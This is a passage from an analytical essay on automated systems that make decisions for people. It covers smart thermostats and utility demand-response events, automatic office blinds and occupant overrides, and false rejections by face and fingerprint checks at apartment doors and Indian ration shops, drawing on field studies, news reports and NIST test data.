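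Nest Labs' own field trial has a similar weakness, because the number of adjustments people make can't show whether a house was being cooled while it was empty. Over six weeks, people with the redesigned software adjusted the temperature 8% less often than a comparison group with the old version, and edited their schedules 31% less often. Both groups believed they had the new version, so fading novelty doesn't easily explain the difference, and the new schedules may well have suited people better while they were at home. The participants' opinions are also weak evidence, since 46% of those with the new software preferred it, but so did 36% of the comparison group, who had never received it.

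### Asking before changing the schedule

The system can instead suggest a change and wait for approval. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (2016), report on a trial of this approach in 36 homes with Nest thermostats during the summer of 2014. One group programmed the thermostats by hand, and a second used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. A third received an email from a system called ThermoCoach, which had monitored when each home was occupied. The email offered three new schedules beside the current one, with estimates of how much energy each would save and how it would affect comfort, and the schedule changed only if someone clicked a button.

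The ThermoCoach group saved 12.4% more energy than the automated group and 4.7% more than the group that programmed by hand. Eight of its 13 homes adopted a new schedule. The groups were small, the trial covered one summer, and 25 of the 36 homes included someone with a master's degree or doctorate, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result counts against the assumption that asking people for a decision must increase energy use.

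But users could approve a schedule without understanding it. A participant whom the researchers call Liz accepted one that included a setting of 83°F (28°C), higher than she had expected. Whenever she noticed 83°F on the thermostat, she turned it down, but she never thought to check the schedule. Her overrides didn't affect later days, while those of the family with the pregnant guest affected them too much. Liz sensibly suggested that if someone keeps overriding a schedule, the system should point this out and propose another.

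By 2026, Google was selling a thermostat that includes some of these ideas. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes settings for automatic changes, suggestions that the user can accept or reject, and no changes. When someone adjusts the temperature, a message shows that the thermostat is learning from it, and in automatic mode the app sends a notification of any changes. Both notices come close to incidental intelligibility. Users can also erase everything the thermostat has learned about their temperature preferences, which might have satisfied the man who couldn't train his thermostat to make different assumptions.

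Exception flagging is only partly available. Newer models let people hold a temperature for up to 24 hours, and Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* gives visitors' comfort as one reason to do so. Google doesn't say there whether Smart Schedule learns from held temperatures. If it does, a hold postpones the schedule but could also change it. The ThermoCoach trial gives some support to the suggestions setting, but it tested a different system, which modelled when people were at home and offered several complete schedules.

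Older Nest thermostats have become harder to inspect. On 25 October 2025, Google disconnected the first two generations from its apps, according to its *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*. Owners can still control them at the wall, but can no longer receive notifications or check or change anything from a phone. Participants in the 2012 study had used those apps to find out what their thermostats were doing.

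### When the utility changes the temperature

An electricity company can also change the settings on a household's thermostat to reduce the load on the grid at busy times. This practice, called demand response, applies to customers who have enrolled, usually in return for a payment. Under one such programme, the utility notifies Google, whose servers then change the thermostat's temperature setting. The user can normally override the change by turning the dial.

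In June 2021, during hot weather in Texas, several families found their homes heating up for no obvious reason. Karen Rogers, in Galveston, searched her thermostat's activity log and found a "saving event" that the utility had started, KPRC 2 reported in *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021). In the Houston area, a mother turned the temperature down before taking a nap with her baby, and they woke up sweating. She got the phone alert about a three-hour energy-saving event only afterwards, according to Government Technology.

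The television host Tucker Carlson said that power companies had done this without people's permission. Mulder (2021) checked the claim for PolitiFact in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* and rated it false. The customers had enrolled in Smart Savers Texas in return for a chance to win $5,000 towards their energy bills. The program could raise the temperature by up to four degrees, two to ten times a summer, and customers could opt out of any increase at the thermostat or in its app.

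Customers had an override, but some didn't know they had been enrolled. The Houston family's thermostat had come with a home security package, and it is unclear why they didn't know. Even customers who remember signing up can't opt out while asleep.

It was also hard to tell who was responsible. CenterPoint Energy, the utility, told KPRC 2 that it orders an event and a separate company, EnergyHub, then adjusts the thermostats. At least some of that week's adjustments were part of a test CenterPoint held on the afternoon of 16 June. A customer with a complaint might reasonably have contacted the thermostat maker, the security firm, EnergyHub or the utility. A year later, KPRC 2 found that another Texas supplier, TriEagle, couldn't tell a customer how it decided to adjust thermostats or by how many degrees, although he too could opt out (*You may be giving others access to change your home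 thermostat*, 2022).

A survey from Colorado gives a better idea of how often people notice. The consultancy Guidehouse evaluated AC Rewards, a programme run by the utility Xcel Energy, which published the results with its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). In the summer of 2020, Xcel held 15 events, each lasting four or six hours with a four-degree change. Customers generally learned of an event while it was under way, from the thermostat or because the house felt different. On average, 20% of respondents said they had opted out, but among those who knew about the event, 44% said so. If only people who knew could opt out, these figures imply that fewer than half of the respondents knew.

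Discomfort was not a reliable signal of an event either. When Guidehouse surveyed 83 customers on a day without an event, nearly half still reported a change in comfort. The consultants recommended more advance notice, and in April 2022 Xcel committed to improving its communication about events. But better notice would probably lead more people to opt out, which gives a utility some reason not to notify customers thoroughly.

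That August, Xcel removed the override. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and saw a message that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". It stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* (2022) reports the company's confirmation that 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours, after an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with heavy use of air conditioning. Xcel said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override an event.

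Talarico had much better notice than the families in Texas, since the message appeared where he was trying to change the temperature and gave a reason, but he could not override the decision. Xcel's website had said that customers could not override events in rare system emergencies, 9NEWS reported, but Talarico did not know this could happen.

There is a serious argument for such a lock, because if 44% of the customers who know about an event opt out, a utility could lose much of the reduction in electricity use that it needs to keep the power on. The argument is weaker where heat endangers someone's health, and that person would need a way to override the lock even in an emergency.

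Utilities still advertise control without qualification. The Arizona utility APS promises advance notice and the ability to adjust the thermostat at any time. In 2024, Google told prospective members of Xcel Energy's programme that they would always remain in control, but also warned of "critical" events if the grid was in need. By August 2026, the programme's enrolment page promised that customers could opt out of "any event, any time" and did not mention emergencies. If the full terms still allow a lock, a customer who relies on that promise will discover this when the thermostat locks, as Talarico did.

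## Automatic blinds in offices

Office workers can see and hear a motorised blind come down, so this decision is much easier to notice than a heating change that takes an hour to reach anyone. But they usually didn't buy the system or choose its settings, and the blind's movement doesn't show why it moved. In a shared office, overriding the blind also changes the light for everyone else who shares the window.

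### How the controller decides

Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades*, describe an automatic blind controller in an open-plan office in Vittorio Veneto, Italy, with a glass wall facing south-west. If the sun is in the occupants' field of view and its radiation exceeds 250 watts per square metre, the controller lowers the blind and tilts the slats to block the beam. Once the sun has moved out of view and the radiation has dropped below the threshold, the slats return to horizontal, but the blind stays down. Occupants can change the height or tilt at a touchscreen, which pauses the automation for 30 minutes.

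This controller infers glare from the position and strength of the sun rather than detecting it, so it treats someone who likes sun on the desk the same as someone squinting at a screen. An override also lasts only as long as the pause, so a person who opens the slats at one o'clock to look at the hills may see them close again at half past.

Other designers use different measurements and thresholds. In *Lightswitch-2002*, a computer model of how people use lights and blinds, Reinhart (2004) has the automatic blind close when more than 50 watts per square metre of direct sun reaches the desk. For *Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights*, Lolli, Nocente and colleagues (2019) placed a light meter on a desk in a laboratory in Trondheim, Norway, and lowered the blind when the reading passed 3,000 lux. They had first tried 2,000 lux, but the blind let so little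 light through that the ceiling lights came on. They raised the limit to use less electric light, knowing this might increase glare.

Anyone dazzled at 2,900 lux in that room is therefore subject to someone else's compromise between glare and electricity use. The Italian rule also involves a compromise, since the blinds stay down partly to make them last longer. Occupants tend to have other priorities. De la Barra, Luna-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Automated Façades on Occupants*, reviewed 26 studies and found that people often overrode the controls to get more daylight or a better view, or because the system had failed to stop glare. Twenty of the studies tested fixed rules, and only five tested adaptive controllers.

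### Forty offices in Eindhoven

Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), in *Building automation and perceived control*, studied 40 offices in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, for five months. The exterior blinds moved automatically, but occupants could override them or switch off the automatic mode. Occupants made 73.6% of the 3,433 recorded adjustments. In most of the offices, the automatic mode was permanently off.

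The 73.6% is the share of adjustments made by users, not the rate at which they disagreed with the automation. Where the automatic mode is off, users make every adjustment, and none of these can reverse an automatic decision. Suppose users in seven out of ten offices have switched it off and adjust the blinds ten times per office. In the other three, the blinds move automatically 25 times in total and nobody touches them. Users then make 70 of the 95 adjustments, or 73.7%, without reversing any automatic decision.

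Ten offices that all left the automation on could produce the same percentage if their occupants reversed all 25 automatic movements and made 45 other adjustments. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how often occupants reversed an automatic movement.

Use of the off switch is better evidence of what people thought of the system. Someone who switches the automation off rejects all its future decisions at once, though a count of blind movements may not include that action. But it doesn't show their reason, since a person might switch the automation off because the motor is distracting, even if the blind usually stops in a sensible place.

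In each office, the blinds moved less than once a day on average. Users lowered them more when it was sunnier, but sunshine accounted for only about an eighth of the variation (a correlation of 0.354). A controller based only on sunshine would therefore have predicted their behaviour poorly. According to the review by de la Barra and colleagues, these office workers adjusted the blinds both to improve their connection with the outside and to shut out visual distractions. They weren't worried about privacy, because they were on the third floor.

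People who used the manual mode rated their comfort slightly lower than those who used the automatic mode. Manual control may have worked less well for them, or people who were already uncomfortable may have been more likely to switch the automation off.

The operator had a clearer interest in keeping the automation on. *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* (Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues, 2014) divided the occupants into four types, one that used the automatic mode and three that worked the blinds by hand, and simulated the energy needed for heating and cooling. The automatic group used about a third as much as the manual groups. An operator seeing that result might be tempted to remove the off switch, much as Xcel locked its customers' thermostats, but the simulation doesn't measure what the occupants would lose.

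### When people raise the blind again

An earlier German study comes closer to measuring disagreement because its figure, unlike the Dutch percentage, counts only automatic decisions that somebody could reverse. In *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, Reinhart and Voss (2003) monitored ten private and two-person offices with automatic blinds that occupants could override, from March to December 2000. Lolli and colleagues report that when the system lowered the blinds to reduce sunlight, people raised them again in 88% of cases.

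All the occupants used the blinds themselves to keep out direct sunlight above 50 watts per square metre, so they didn't object to shade as such. Reinhart and Voss found them more willing to accept automatic opening than automatic closing, and the volunteers in Vittorio Veneto also preferred the blinds to open. A designer could therefore have the system warn occupants before it closes a blind but not before it opens one. Ten offices are too few to show how common an 88% reversal rate would be elsewhere.

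In Trondheim the automation failed in the opposite direction, sometimes leaving the room slightly bright. Eleven people worked in two rooms that were identical except that one had automatic blinds and ceiling lights and the other had manual ones. They rated the light "just right" 67% of the time in the automatic room, where they controlled only a desk lamp, and 81% of the time in the manual room. They found it slightly bright 22% of the time in the automatic room and 3% of the time in the manual room.

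People with their own controls kept the desk darker, at an average of 1,120 lux compared with 1,578. Not everyone used both rooms, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. But the result fits the decision to raise the threshold. Lowering every threshold would help only the occupants in Trondheim, who often got too little shade, and not the German occupants, who got shade they didn't want.

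### Announcing the next movement

Automatic blinds could signal their movements in advance. Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving*, using two experiments with 72 participants and a virtual window. They added an interface that showed the blind's status and what it was about to do. Compared with the original system, participants were more satisfied, made fewer corrections after automatic movements, and followed the system's suggestions more often.

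The paper presents this as a way to increase acceptance and so achieve the expected energy savings. But fewer corrections don't necessarily mean that the blind was in a better position. People may have understood the reason for a movement and agreed with it. A warning may have made the movement less startling, so fewer people reversed it. Or people may have deferred to a system that seemed reliable.

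A fall in the number of corrections doesn't by itself show that announcements help occupants. Suppose a blind moves 100 times, and 30 movements leave the occupant worse off. Without announcements, the occupant corrects 25 of the 30 bad movements and 10 of the 70 good ones, making 35 corrections. With announcements, the total falls to 25. The announcements have helped if the occupant still corrects the same 25 bad movements and now leaves all the good ones alone. But the total would also be 25 if the occupant corrected only 15 bad movements and the same 10 good ones, and more bad movements would then go uncorrected.

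An experiment could test this by including deliberately bad movements, such as lowering the blind when no sun is coming, and checking whether people still reverse them after an announcement. It would also need to use a real window for several weeks, so that the occupant loses a real view and daylight when the blind wrongly stays down. The higher satisfaction still matters, since people may reasonably prefer a blind that doesn't surprise them even if its decisions are no better.

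In *Interface design for lighting and shading controls*, De la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues (2026) had twenty people try six sets of controls in a small office laboratory in Delft. The controls included switches by the door, switches on the desk, and a tablet with varying amounts of information. While the participants worked at a computer, the lights and the roller shade changed automatically, and the participants then had to restore their original settings.

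Showing the current state of the lights and shade improved the tablet's usability ratings, but adding a message when a task was complete made no meaningful difference. Whether people could easily reach the controls predicted their overall satisfaction much more strongly than the information did. This is plausible because someone with the sun in their eyes already knows the blind is in the wrong place and mainly needs a button within reach.

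One participant said automation "might be frustrating if I can't understand it," but in the questionnaires, acceptance of automation did not appear to depend on how much information people got. This doesn't contradict the 2016 experiments, which counted what people did with the blind. The Delft researchers told everyone to restore the settings, so nobody had to decide whether an automatic change was worth overriding. The participants were also all aged 23 to 40 and worked in technical fields. De la Barra and colleagues call for tests that measure overrides.

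### Feeling in control and having control

People may value a control they never use. A pilot experiment in Fribourg, Switzerland, compared two identical office rooms, one where people could open the window and adjust the shading, and one that was fully automated with no override. Nineteen people spent an hour in each. Seven reported being more satisfied or comfortable in the manual room, though only three of them had moved the window. The researchers concluded that the possibility of control can itself act as a placebo.

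The data are too weak to support this. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave the manual room an average overall rating of 0.64 at the end and the automated room 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings for light and temperature didn't differ significantly either. The automated shading and ventilation never activated during the sessions, so nobody experienced an automatic decision they might have wanted to reverse. At most, the experiment suggests that some people dislike having no controls even when nothing has gone wrong.

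A study in Vittorio Veneto suggests that automation doesn't necessarily make people feel powerless. Luna-Navarro and colleagues studied 11 volunteers during three periods of 17 days. In the first and third, the blinds were automatic, but people could override them. In the second, people had to adjust the blinds by hand. The volunteers were significantly more satisfied with their personal control, and with the indoor environment in general, during the automatic periods. When adjusting the blinds by hand, they tended to close them only after the glare or heat had begun to bother them.

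However, ratings of personal control don't measure how much control people actually have. Satisfaction with control rose and fell with satisfaction with temperature and daylight, so people may have felt more in control because they were comfortable. The volunteers could move the blinds in all three periods. Automation protected them from the sun earlier, but they could no longer be certain that a setting would last longer than half an hour.

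The volunteers were evenly split on whether the automation was disruptive, and they reported more discomfort from a lack of daylight and views during the automatic periods. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Permasteelisa, a façade company, and the weather differed between the periods. The study is still good evidence that automation with an override can suit an office better than manual blinds, at least near the window.

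### One blind, several people

Desks in the Italian office stood between 2.5 and 10 metres from the glass. At the nearest desks, the temperature exceeded 27°C for 73 hours in the manual period, compared with 12 and 19 hours in the automatic ones. The closed slats that protected these desks from the heat also darkened the back of the room, where people got little heat from the sun anyway. Complaints about too little daylight or view in the automatic periods came especially from people at the back, who also felt they had little control over the blinds.

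Suppose Anna sits by the window and closes the slats because the sun is in her eyes. Marco, nine metres away, sees the room go dark. He can't tell from the movement whether Anna or the controller closed the slats, so he may think he is overruling a machine when he opens them again. His override also pauses the automation for half an hour, during which Anna has to adjust the slats herself to block the sun.

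Researchers know much less about shared offices than about people who work alone. De la Barra and colleagues found only a few studies of automated façades in shared offices. Reinhart warned that his model, which covers private and two-person offices, doesn't apply to open-plan ones, where individuals have no sense of personal control over their surroundings. The Italian study may understate the conflict, because the volunteers came in on a weekly rota during the pandemic and the office was less crowded than usual.

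The position of the controls affects who uses them. In the Delft test, 56% of participants wanted the controls on their own desk when they imagined working alone. For a shared office, the wall was the most popular choice, at 44%. Only 39% chose the same position in both cases. A wall control gives everyone access and lets colleagues see who is changing the blind, so Marco would at least know that Anna had closed it.

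But that visibility may also discourage people from using the controls. De la Barra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people in shared offices avoid wall controls for fear of conflict. Reinhart notes that people are also less willing to interrupt their work and walk to a switch by the door than to use one within reach. Moving the controls to the wall could therefore reduce overrides without making anyone happier with the blinds.

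Some researchers want controllers to predict what people prefer, and one proposal in the 2022 review is to store a separate profile for each person in the room. Combining the profiles remains a technical problem. Even if the profiles were perfect, somebody would have to decide how much each preference counts when Anna wants shade and Marco wants daylight. Neither can settle that with an override, so they would have to agree, or ask whoever manages the office to set a rule or move a desk.

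## Biometric checks that refuse the right person: apartment doors and ration shops

A face-recognition lock that makes a mistake can leave someone outside their own home, whereas people behind an automatic blind that closes at the wrong moment still have a room and usually a switch. Biometric systems recognise people by their bodies, most often by face or fingerprint. A false rejection happens when the system fails to recognise someone who is enrolled. The person at the door knows at once that something went wrong, but they usually don't know why and may have no other way in.

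### From a face to a yes or no

The operator of a face lock first enrols each resident by taking a reference photo. Software finds the face in the photo and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Each time the resident comes home, a camera at the door takes a new photo, and the software makes a second template, compares it with the first and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the door opens. Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition* that the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition algorithms.

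Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, which are not probabilities. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using four algorithms. An algorithm from 2025 scored them 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, while one from 2014 gave them a higher score, 0.562, that counted as a failure on its own scale. A resident who obtained the door's log and found a score of 0.56 beside their refusal couldn't interpret it without knowing the algorithm and the threshold.

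Suppose Grace scores 71 against her own template on a bright morning but 58 on a wet evening. Her sister Ruth, who lives elsewhere and looks like her, scores 61 against it. A threshold of 65 keeps Ruth out but also refuses Grace in the evening. Lowering the threshold to 55 lets Grace in both times, but it also lets Ruth in as Grace, which is a false match: the system treats one person as another. No threshold gets all three cases right, because Grace's evening score is lower than Ruth's.

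This is why lowering false rejections raises false matches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* states that, for a given algorithm, if one error rate goes up, the other must go down. This rule applies to moving the threshold, not to every improvement. Grother shows that both error rates rise as people turn their heads away from the camera, so a better-placed camera could reduce both. A lamp over the door might raise Grace's evening score to 68, and a threshold of 65 would then work for both sisters.

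The threshold also depends on how many people the software has to consider. If residents show only their faces, it must search through everyone enrolled. In a building with 3,200 enrolled residents and a false-match rate of 3 in 100,000 per comparison, a stranger has about a 9% chance of matching somebody if the comparisons are independent. At a rate of one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.3%, but reaching that rate with the same algorithm requires a higher threshold, which refuses more residents. Some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so these figures are only a rough guide. If a resident first holds up a key fob, the software has just one template to check, though a resident with a working fob might reasonably ask why the camera is needed.

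### What the tests measure

Good algorithms now make few mistakes on the photos that NIST uses. In March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a newcomer ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms in a test on border-crossing photos. It falsely rejected 1.08% of pairs of photos of the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons. The leaders had lower error rates. Fingerprint software also does well. In the results that NIST last updated in November 2026, five leading entries falsely rejected between 0.18% and 0.29% of single fingers. That test allowed one false match per 10,000, a much looser setting, so these figures don't show that fingers work better than faces.

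Averages like these can hide large differences between groups, which NIST had already measured by sex, age and race or country of birth in 2019. The most striking differences are in false matches. Grother reports how often one recent algorithm, at a single fixed threshold, mistook photos of two different men aged 20 to 35 for the same man. This happened in about one in 24,000 comparisons when both men were born in Poland, about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, and about one in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam.

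In one NIST example, from a test that searched a large collection of photos, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for European women. The collection held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. NIST warns against applying the figure to other collections. An apartment building with many residents of the same origin could still have a security problem that doesn't show in the average rate.

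NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces differences in false rejections between groups largely to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin. A camera that isn't adjusted for height also photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. False matches differ between groups even in excellent photos, partly because the developers may have trained the software on too few faces from some groups. A landlord can therefore prevent many false rejections with better lighting and a second camera, but needs a different algorithm or threshold to reduce false matches.

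As NIST explains, a system normally uses one threshold for everyone because it can't adjust itself to whoever is in the photo. If a landlord raises the threshold because the lock mistakes residents of one background for each other, the lock will also refuse more people of every background, including those it already had trouble recognising because of the lighting.

### Why a door is harder

A landlord can't tell from any of these rates how often the lock will refuse residents at a particular entrance. In a report card for one algorithm, NIST (2026) expects false rejections at a given threshold to vary between sets of photos, mainly because of image quality and ageing. Airport photos are taken at a counter where people stop and face a camera, whereas residents may reach an apartment door in the dark, wearing a hat, or looking down at the step or a child.

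Grother describes face recognition as working within a "capture envelope", a range of pose, light, expression, blur and face covering. On one slide, the envelope allows a face to turn or tilt up and down by 5 degrees and lean sideways by 8. Good software tolerates much more. When Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a collection with 12 million other people, ten algorithms found it using a full-profile photo taken ten years later. But the test involved only one man's face, and a landlord can't learn from it how well a particular lock works for a wheelchair user whose face the camera captures from above.

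Children are harder still to recognise. Grother reports that when a 2024 algorithm searched 1.6 million border photos for people who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. A check at one building is much easier than a search of that size, so a door should miss fewer people. But faces would still change after enrolment, and a family could easily stay in an apartment for ten years. The remedy is to take a new photo every year or two, which depends on someone remembering to do it.

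NIST also tests only the algorithm, which is one part of an entry system. Grother's diagram of a complete system adds a check on image quality and another for attacks, such as someone holding up a photo of a resident. Either check could turn away a genuine resident before the software compares any faces. The network or the lock can also fail, and all of these failures look the same to someone standing outside.

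### Sixty-four refusals a day

In a complex of 1,600 households that each make four entries a day, a lock that falsely rejects 1% of entries would refuse 64 of the 6,400 each day. If the refusals fell evenly, each household would be refused about once every 25 days, which most people would consider a nuisance.

Suppose that all 64 daily refusals fall on 80 households, because of a badly lit entrance or old photos. These households make 320 entries a day, and the lock refuses one in five. Each household is refused 0.8 times a day on average, or between five and six times a week, while the other 1,520 are never refused. The landlord can accurately report that the lock works 99% of the time and that 95% of households have never had a problem.

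A second attempt can fail for the same reason as the first, because the light over the door and the photo on file haven't changed. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of failing, only 4% of those households' entries would fail twice in a row. The shared conditions make repeat failures more common than that. NIST uses "false reject rate" for whole transactions, in which a person may make several attempts, and another term for single comparisons. A landlord comparing products would need to know which rate a salesperson is quoting.

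The landlord may not be able to find the 80 households in the lock's records either. When a door that relies only on face recognition refuses someone, it hasn't identified them, so the log entry has no name. A refused resident and a stranger trying to get in leave the same kind of entry. Someone reading the log could easily mistake Grace's refusals on wet evenings for intruders being kept out, and conclude that the lock was working properly.

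If residents show a fob first, the log can link each refusal to a household, and the landlord can look for households with far more refusals than the rest. But the log also gives the landlord a detailed record of when people come and go, which many tenants would object to. A less intrusive check is to have volunteers from different households test the door at several times of day, and to publish the worst results along with the average.

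### Two New York buildings

In 2013, face recognition replaced keys at Knickerbocker Village, a housing complex in Manhattan. Residents reported that it locked them out. These reports can't establish an error rate, because people don't report the times the door opened. They also can't show whether the camera, the software or the lock was at fault. But they are consistent with the effect of false rejections in a building without keys. A resident whom the camera doesn't recognise has to wait for a neighbour or find a member of staff, when a key would have let them in within seconds.

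The age of the software matters too. In Grother's test with the Lennon photos, both algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while the two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. A landlord may expect an entry system to last for decades, but software from 2013 would now be very outdated. Grother names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that allow for regular updates. Tenants don't sign those contracts and have no obvious way to find out how old the software in their front door is.

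When the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn announced a plan to replace key fobs with face recognition, tenants opposed the system before it was installed. Wiltz (2019), in *Cities and States Push Back on Facial Recognition Software*, reported that Fabian Rogers, a 24-year-old tenant, wanted to know what would happen if he didn't comply and whether he could face eviction. As a young Black man, he also worried that his biometric data would end up in a police line-up even though he had never been arrested. He said most of the tenants were people of color and were already concerned about overpolicing in the neighbourhood.

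A more accurate lock would not have resolved either objection. Rogers's first question is about people who refuse to enrol, for whom the error rate is irrelevant. His second is about what else the operator or the police might do with the photos, including comparing them with a watchlist, where the dangerous error is a false match.

The tenants took their objections to the state's housing regulator, and in November 2019 the landlord dropped the plan. The tenants kept their fobs, but the regulator didn't rule on whether a landlord may require face recognition, because there was no longer a plan to consider.

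They had several advantages over someone whom a working lock has just refused. From the announcement, they knew about the system and who was behind it, and they could object together while their fobs still opened the door. Because their apartments were rent-stabilised, they could also take the matter to a public body. At Knickerbocker Village, residents could complain only after the change, perhaps while locked out.

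### Fingerprints for grain

India's public distribution system supplies cheap or free grain through local ration shops. To collect it, a customer in many states has to press a finger on a machine at the counter. The machine sends the print for comparison with the one on file under the customer's Aadhaar number, the national identity number that most Indians have. Usually any member of the household can do this for the others.

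A customer at a ration shop can see and touch the fingerprint reader, and the dealer announces the result. But the cause of a refusal is as unclear as it is at the apartment door. Years of manual work may have worn the finger smooth, the network may be down, or an official may never have linked the household's ration card to an Aadhaar number. The customer may also be unable to verify that the check failed at all, and a dealer who wants to sell the grain elsewhere has a reason to say that it did.

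NIST's laboratory rates suggest that matching software alone should cause few refusals. In a shop serving 500 households once a month, a false rejection rate of 0.18% to 0.29% would affect about one household a month, and trying a second finger or another family member would often solve the problem. The real rate could be far higher in ration shops where sensors are dirty or customers' fingers are damaged. A widow who lives alone is also at greater risk than a household of five, because she has no relative at home who can scan a finger instead. If one adult in 20 has prints that never work, and the problem strikes adults independently, the check shuts out one in 20 people who live alone but only one in 400 households with two adults.

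The best evidence on how such checks affect people comes from the state of Jharkhand. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used a large randomised experiment and natural experiments to study reforms that introduced stricter biometric requirements there. In the randomised experiment, the areas that introduced fingerprint checks first were randomly chosen. Since the early and late areas should otherwise have been alike on average, differences between them could be attributed to the checks. In a natural experiment, researchers don't assign the change at random. They compare what happened before and after it, or between places that it affected differently, and have to argue that nothing else explains the result.

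They found that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The figure includes people who lost access only temporarily, but even one month without grain is serious for a family that depends on it.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected that public summaries by Muralidharan and colleagues gave the impression that their study had produced experimental evidence of less "leakage" (grain that goes missing before it reaches the people it is meant for) after the fingerprint checks came in. The study, Drèze and his co-authors wrote, "does nothing of the sort". Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation.

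The dispute is about which reform had which effects. The state first required fingerprints and only later began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If the records showed that a dealer should still have stock, the state sent less in the next delivery. The evidence that leakage fell comes from this second stage, which the researchers did not randomise. The randomised part of the study, which is its strongest, therefore doesn't support the claim that requiring fingerprints alone reduced theft.

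Defenders of the checks can fairly reply that the second stage needed the records created by the first. Without authenticated sales, the state couldn't have known how much grain a shop should have left. Officials also argue that checks stop dealers from drawing rations in the names of people who never came, and stolen grain hurts poor families too. But these are reasons to use fingerprints to audit dealers, and an audit doesn't require every customer to pass. If 97 customers out of 100 authenticate and the dealer serves the other three by another method, the state still has a good record of what the shop sold.

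The second stage also created a new way for customers to be refused part of their ration, even when their fingerprints matched. A calculation about the shop's stock would reduce its grain delivery, and a dealer who had already sold off the surplus would then have less to hand out. The customer would need to know how the state had worked out the delivery and who could correct it, which an explanation of the fingerprint result would not tell them.

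In October 2017 India's central government told the states not to deny people grain just because they lacked an Aadhaar number or because authentication had failed. This gives a refused customer a strong argument, but they have to persuade the dealer, who may not know the rule or may prefer to ignore it. The customer may not know it either, and someone who believes the machine's decision is final will go home without grain. The state's records may show only that the household didn't collect its ration that month.

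Since 2025 Indian authorities have been moving towards face checks. These should help people with worn fingerprints, but they can fail in bad light, as they do at apartment doors, and the photo on file may be more than ten years old. Whether fewer people go without rations depends on whether shops add face checks or replace fingerprint checks with them. Suppose each check fails for 2% of customers, independently of the other. If a shop offers both, only 0.04% of customers fail both. If it replaces fingerprints with faces, 2% still fail, but they are mostly different people.

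### What makes a fallback real

A fallback is another way to get the same access when the automated check fails, such as a key or a staffed desk. NIST assumes there is one when it describes a false rejection at a secure building as the inconvenience of having to try again or find another way to prove who you are. That is reasonable for an office with a receptionist, but not for a tenant at midnight whose only other option is a management office that opens at nine.

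How quickly a fallback has to work depends on what the person is waiting for. At a front door it has to work within a minute or so, which in practice means the resident carries a fob or someone is on duty. In a ration shop it has to work on the same visit, because a customer who has to come back next week loses another day's wages and may find the grain has run out.

Staff also need to know that they may use the fallback. A doorman can't serve as one if he recognises Grace but has orders to admit only people the camera accepts. Accuracy doesn't justify those orders, at least for residents he knows. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry, but thinks that people may do better with faces they know well, and with twins and siblings. So a doorman who has worked in the building for ten years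 may be better than the lock at telling Grace from Ruth, though a guard on a first shift, comparing a face with an identity card, probably isn't.

Residents mustn't be penalized for using the fallback either. A fee for a spare fob is an obvious penalty, but so is a long wait, a scolding, or a log entry that marks the resident as suspicious. Rogers's question about eviction is relevant here too, because if only people the camera has rejected can have a fob, tenants who don't want to give the landlord their face still have no choice.

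Operators object that if every resident keeps a fob, the face lock adds convenience but little security, because a thief with a stolen fob can walk past the camera. They are right, and a landlord should probably admit this when deciding whether to buy the system. A lost fob can at least be cancelled, unlike a face. A landlord who wants more security could require both a fob and a face scan, but then every false rejection shuts someone out again, and the building needs a person at the desk day and night.

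The same objection is stronger in a ration shop, because the person who operates the fallback may be the one the check is meant to catch. A dealer who can record "fingerprint failed" and hand out grain anyway can also record it for customers who never came. Sending a code to the customer's phone makes this harder but excludes people without a phone. Another option is to let the dealer serve anyone on the list without a fingerprint match, have the customer sign, and send an inspector to shops that record unusually many of these exceptions. If most shops with 500 households record about ten a month and one records 150, an inspector should visit that shop. Its exceptions shouldn't be capped, because the high number could come from theft or from a village with many elderly stonebreakers, whose fingerprints may be worn.

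Counting exceptions also helps at the apartment door. In the invented complex, the landlord couldn't learn from the lock which households it kept refusing. If refused residents opened the door with a fob right afterwards, the same 80 households would appear in the fob records week after week, and the landlord could take new photos of them or fix the light.

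## Face recognition in British shops

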